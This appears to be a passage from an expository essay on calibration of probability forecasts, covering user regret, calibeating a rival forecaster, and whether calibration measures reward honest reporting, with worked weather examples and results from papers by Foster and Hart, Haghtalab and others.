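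In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2025) define a scoring rule for each user, in which the penalty for a forecast is the user's loss from acting on it. Such a rule is proper, meaning the true probability minimises the expected penalty. The user's regret per day equals the calibration score under this rule. If the ordinary squared calibration score tends to zero, so does the score under every bounded proper rule. So if a forecaster is calibrated, regret per day tends to zero for every user with bounded losses. Conversely, a forecaster who achieves this for all such users must be calibrated.

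A good Brier score doesn't give the same protection. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that optimising forecasts for any single scoring rule can't guarantee low regret for every user. For example, Foster and Hart describe weather that alternates between dry and rainy days, and a forecaster who quotes the proportion of rainy days so far, starting with 50%. His forecasts are 50%, 0%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40% and so on, and his Brier score approaches 0.25, the best that any constant forecast could achieve. But a person who takes an umbrella when the forecast is 50% or more carries it on every dry day and gets wet on every rainy one. If she had carried it every day, she would have been right half the time.

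She is misled, as she was by the defensive forecaster, because she acts on a sharp threshold. Users whose losses change gradually with the forecast are safer. A shopkeeper deciding how many umbrellas to stock loses little if the forecast is 49.9% instead of 50.1%.

### When the user knows something extra

Regret as defined so far compares the user only with rules that use the forecast alone. In the persistent weather described earlier, suppose the person with the umbrella follows the forecaster who says 50% every day, and so carries it every day, for a daily loss of 1. But she also remembers yesterday's weather. After a dry day it rains only 20% of the time, so leaving the umbrella at home would have given her an average loss of only 0.8. By following the forecast, she loses an average of 0.2 more than she needed to on those days, which are half of all days.

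She would avoid this loss if the forecaster were calibrated at every forecast value on days after rain and, separately, on days after dry weather. The earlier calculation then applies within each set, so she couldn't have done better by combining the forecast with yesterday's weather than by following the forecast alone. Foster and Hart prove more generally that the regret of a user with private information equals the calibration score when we sort the days by both the forecast and that information. More detailed information never reduces this regret. A forecaster can therefore serve many users who know different things by including each kind of day in the list of sets, and a longer list raises the error only slightly.

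The forecaster must match the frequencies at each forecast value within a set, not only on average over the set. Lehrer's forecaster always says 0% or 100%, and his average forecast is right both after rain and after dry days. But in this weather it rains on 32% of the days when he says 0%. If the user leaves her umbrella at home on those days, she loses an average of 1.28 a day, so she would do better to ignore him and carry it.

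### Beating a forecaster by his calibration error

A rival's forecast is also information. In the persistent weather example, a rival might forecast 70% after rain and 30% after a dry day. He recognises which days are likely to be wet, but his probabilities are too close to 50%. His Brier score of 0.17 is the sum of a refinement score of 0.16, which reflects how well he sorts the days, and a calibration score of 0.01, which is the penalty for stating the wrong probabilities.

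A weather forecaster could remove his calibration score by switching to a method that guarantees calibration, but such methods ignore what he knows about the weather. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart asked whether a forecaster can gain calibration without losing expertise. They define one forecaster as "calibeating" another if, in the long run, the first's Brier score is no higher than the second's refinement score. The first's Brier score is then lower than the second's by at least the second's calibration score.

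This is easy in hindsight, since we can replace each forecast with the frequency of rain on the days when the rival used it. Foster and Hart show that almost the same method works day by day. The calibeater waits for the rival's forecast, then announces the proportion of rainy days among past days with the same rival forecast. When the timid rival says 30%, the calibeater soon says about 20%.

To see why this costs so little, take the days on which the rival announced one particular number. Let x be the outcome on the k-th of these days and A the average of the earlier outcomes. The calibeater says A and pays (x − A)². By a standard formula for updating a variance, the new outcome raises the sum of the squared distances from the group's own average by (1 − 1/k)(x − A)². The calibeater therefore pays (x − A)²/k more than that, which is at most 1/k. Over n such days the excess is at most 1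 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is no more than 1 + ln n. If the rival uses N different numbers, the calibeater's Brier score after T days exceeds the rival's refinement score by at most

N × (1 + ln T)/T.

For the timid rival and 10,000 days this is 0.002, much less than the 0.01 that the calibeater gains. The bound holds for any weather and any rival, even if the two are coordinated against the calibeater, and the calibeater doesn't randomise. The rival's labels don't have to be numbers, so he could use "red day" and "blue day".

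Calibeating depends on the rival using few labels. If he announces a new number every day, each group contains a single day, so his refinement score is zero and the calibeater has no earlier days in the group to learn from.

The calibeater's own forecasts may be miscalibrated, in which case someone else could calibeat him. To prevent this, Foster and Hart have him run a separate randomized calibration method for each number the rival uses. He is then calibrated on the days when the rival says 30%, on the days when the rival says 70%, and so on, so the rival's forecasts act as checking rules. If we group days by both the rival's forecast and his own, his forecast in each group is close to the frequency of rain. His Brier score is therefore close to the refinement score of this grouping, which is no higher than the rival's refinement score because splitting groups never raises it. Calibration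 on these sets of days thus makes him at least as accurate as the rival would be if each of the rival's forecasts were replaced by the frequency of rain on the days it was used.

The method extends to several rivals if the calibeater keeps a record for each combination of their forecasts. He can then do better than all of them. If it rained exactly on the days when two rivals disagreed, each rival alone might be no better than someone who always says 50%, but the calibeater would soon be right every day. The error bound is larger, however, because the number of combinations multiplies with each added rival. Three rivals with eleven possible forecasts each produce 1,331 combinations. The bound is then about 0.02 after a million days, but after 10,000 days it is above 1, which is too large to give any guarantee. Foster and Hart also describe more complicated methods with smaller errors.

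### A better score can mean worse decisions

Calibration under the squared score carries over to every bounded proper scoring rule, but calibeating doesn't, as Foster and Hart show with an example of two forecasters over the same ten days.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Days | Rainy days |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 20% | 5 | 1 |
| B | 80% | 5 | 4 |
| C | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| C | 50% | 6 | 3 |
| C | 100% | 2 | 2 |

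Both are perfectly calibrated. C's Brier score is 0.15 and B's is 0.16, so C calibeats B. Suppose a user takes an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is at least 50%, and minds carrying it on a dry day as much as getting caught without it on a wet one. She makes two mistakes in ten days if she follows B and three if she follows C.

C's weakness shows when we sort the days by both forecasts, because it never rained on the days when B said 20% and C said 50%. A forecaster who is calibrated on every such combination calibeats B under every bounded proper scoring rule. Anyone who switches from B to that forecaster gains at least as much as her regret from following B. The user who takes her umbrella at 25% gains 0.1 a day by switching from the timid rival, because she no longer carries it after dry days.

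Quoting past averages gives this guarantee only for scoring rules that change gradually with the forecast. The forecaster who quoted the proportion of rainy days so far used this method against a rival who gives the same forecast every day, and he every time misled the user whose decision changes at a sharp threshold.

### Why a good forecaster may hedge

Unlike the strategist of the previous sections, an expert who knows the true chance of rain has beliefs to report, but a tester who rewards low calibration error may give him a reason not to report them. Seidenfeld (1985), in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, objected that calibration in the short run encourages forecasters to hedge.

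An expert may know, for example, that the chance of rain is 90% on five of the next ten days and 10% on the other five. If he says so, he expects a total calibration error of about 1.18, because chance leaves a gap between the forecast and actual number of rainy days in each group. If he says 50% on all ten days, the gaps in the two groups partly cancel, and he expects an error of only 0.65. The test therefore rewards him for hiding which days are likely to be rainy.

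Under the Brier score, a forecaster expects the lowest penalty when she announces the probability she believes. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Seiringer and colleagues, 2007) considers someone who believes the probability is 0.6 but might announce 0.65. Her expected penalty would be 0.6 × 0.35² + 0.4 × 0.65² = 0.2425, compared with 0.24 for announcing 0.6. In general, announcing a probability that differs by d from her belief adds d² to her expected penalty. In the ten-day example, the honest expert expects a Brier score of 0.09 and the hedger expects 0.25.

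Forecasting over more days doesn't remove the temptation to be dishonest. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes days that come in blocks of three. A fair coin decides the weather on the first day of each block, the second day is always dry and the third is always rainy. An honest expert gives the chance of rain as 50%, 0% and 100%. Over a million days, luck on the coin days gives him a total calibration error of about 230.

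A strategic expert also says 50% on the first day. If it rains, he says 50% again on the second day, which he knows will be dry. If the first day is dry, he says 50% on the third day, which he knows will be rainy. In every block, exactly one of his two 50% days is rainy, so his calibration error is zero. His Brier score is 0.167, twice the honest expert's 0.083. The person who takes her umbrella when the forecast is 25% or higher is also worse off, because in half of the blocks she carries it on a day that he knew would be dry.

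This example depends on days whose weather is certain, but smooth calibration can reward dishonest forecasts without such days. Qiao and Zheng found that for a fair coin, honest forecasts have an error of order √T, while strategic forecasts can have one that grows no faster than a power of log T. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the same gap arises whenever the days are independent and the chances of rain stay away from 0 and 1.

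"Truthfulness of Calibration Measures" calls a measure truthful if an expert who knows the true chances can't lower his expected penalty by announcing something else. It also requires measures to be complete and sound. In the simplest case, where the same coin decides the weather every day, completeness means that the error per day tends to zero for someone who announces the coin's true chance, and soundness means that it doesn't for someone who always announces a different number. The Brier score is truthful but not complete, because a forecaster who correctly says 50% about a fair coin still gets a penalty of 0.25 a day. The existing calibration measures the paper examines are complete and sound, but none is close to truthful.

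### Checking a random half of the days

Haghtalab and colleagues address this by tossing a coin for each day to decide whether it counts, calculating the smooth calibration error on the days that count, and averaging over all possible tosses. They call the result the subsampled smooth calibration error. The strategic expert can no longer rely on a dry day to cancel a rainy one, because the tester may count only one of them. His advantage disappears in the three-day blocks, where both experts have an expected error of about 163 over a million days.

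For every possible law of the weather, the honest expert's error on this measure is at most a constant times the lowest anyone could achieve. A forecaster who knows nothing can also keep the error to order √T without randomising, whatever the weather does. The Brier score has no such guarantee.

| Measure | Total error a forecaster can guarantee | Honest expert against the best strategist |
|---|---|---|
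| Calibration error, sharp bins | T^0.663 | up to order T against 0 |
| Smooth calibration error | order √T | up to order √T against 0 |
| Subsampled smooth calibration error | order √T | within a constant factor |
| Brier score, added over T days | none below order T | always the best |

So there is a conflict between what a forecaster can guarantee and what rewards honesty. An expert who wants a low calibration error can use today's forecast to offset yesterday's errors, as the methods that guarantee calibration do. The Brier score doesn't reward this, but for that reason it also can't tend to zero when the weather is random.

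### How close to truthful can a measure be?

The conflict is milder when the forecaster must submit all his forecasts before seeing any outcomes. For that setting, Hartline and colleagues (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, constructed the averaged two-bin calibration error, a complete and sound measure that rewards honesty exactly. Their construction relies on the variances of independent quantities adding. Suppose a tester draws cases at random, sorts them into two bins by whether the forecast is above some threshold, and squares each bin's total of outcome minus forecast. On average, the sum of these squares has one part proportional to the Brier score and another proportional to the squared average error in each bin. Honest forecasts make both parts as small as possible.

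This fails with daily feedback, because the forecaster can see a bin's total and push it back towards zero. In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove that no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful in this setting, even if the days are independent.

The proof is simplest for measures that ignore the order of the days. Suppose a fair coin decides the weather on each of the first ten days, and the next ten are certain to be rainy. An honest expert says 50% for the first ten days and 100% for the rest. With probability one in 1,024, the first ten days are all dry. His record then shows ten dry days at 50% and ten rainy days at 100%, which looks badly calibrated. If he instead keeps saying 50%, he has ten dry and ten rainy days at 50%, which looks perfectly calibrated. With enough days, any complete and sound measure must give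 the second record a lower penalty, so an expert who plans to lie only in this case has a lower expected penalty than one who is always honest. The general proof changes a calibrated record into a miscalibrated one a day at a time, and finds a day on which lying lowers the expected penalty.

According to Gokul and colleagues, Mingda Qiao and Eric Zhao had also shown that exact truthfulness conflicts with guarantees for people who act on the forecasts.

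But the expert's gain from lying can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues compute a penalty by taking the smooth calibration error per day, subtracting an allowance for luck, counting any negative result as zero, and adding the Brier score with a small weight. An honest expert's calibration error hardly ever exceeds the allowance, so his penalty is almost entirely the Brier part, which honesty minimises. The ratio of his expected penalty to the lowest possible approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the number of days grows.

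The allowance makes this measure less sensitive. If it is T^(-1/4), one of the choices the proof permits, it is about 0.03 a day over a million days, roughly 80 times the error that luck typically produces when each day's weather is a fair coin flip. The measure would penalize a forecaster who is always 2 percentage points too high only through its small Brier part.
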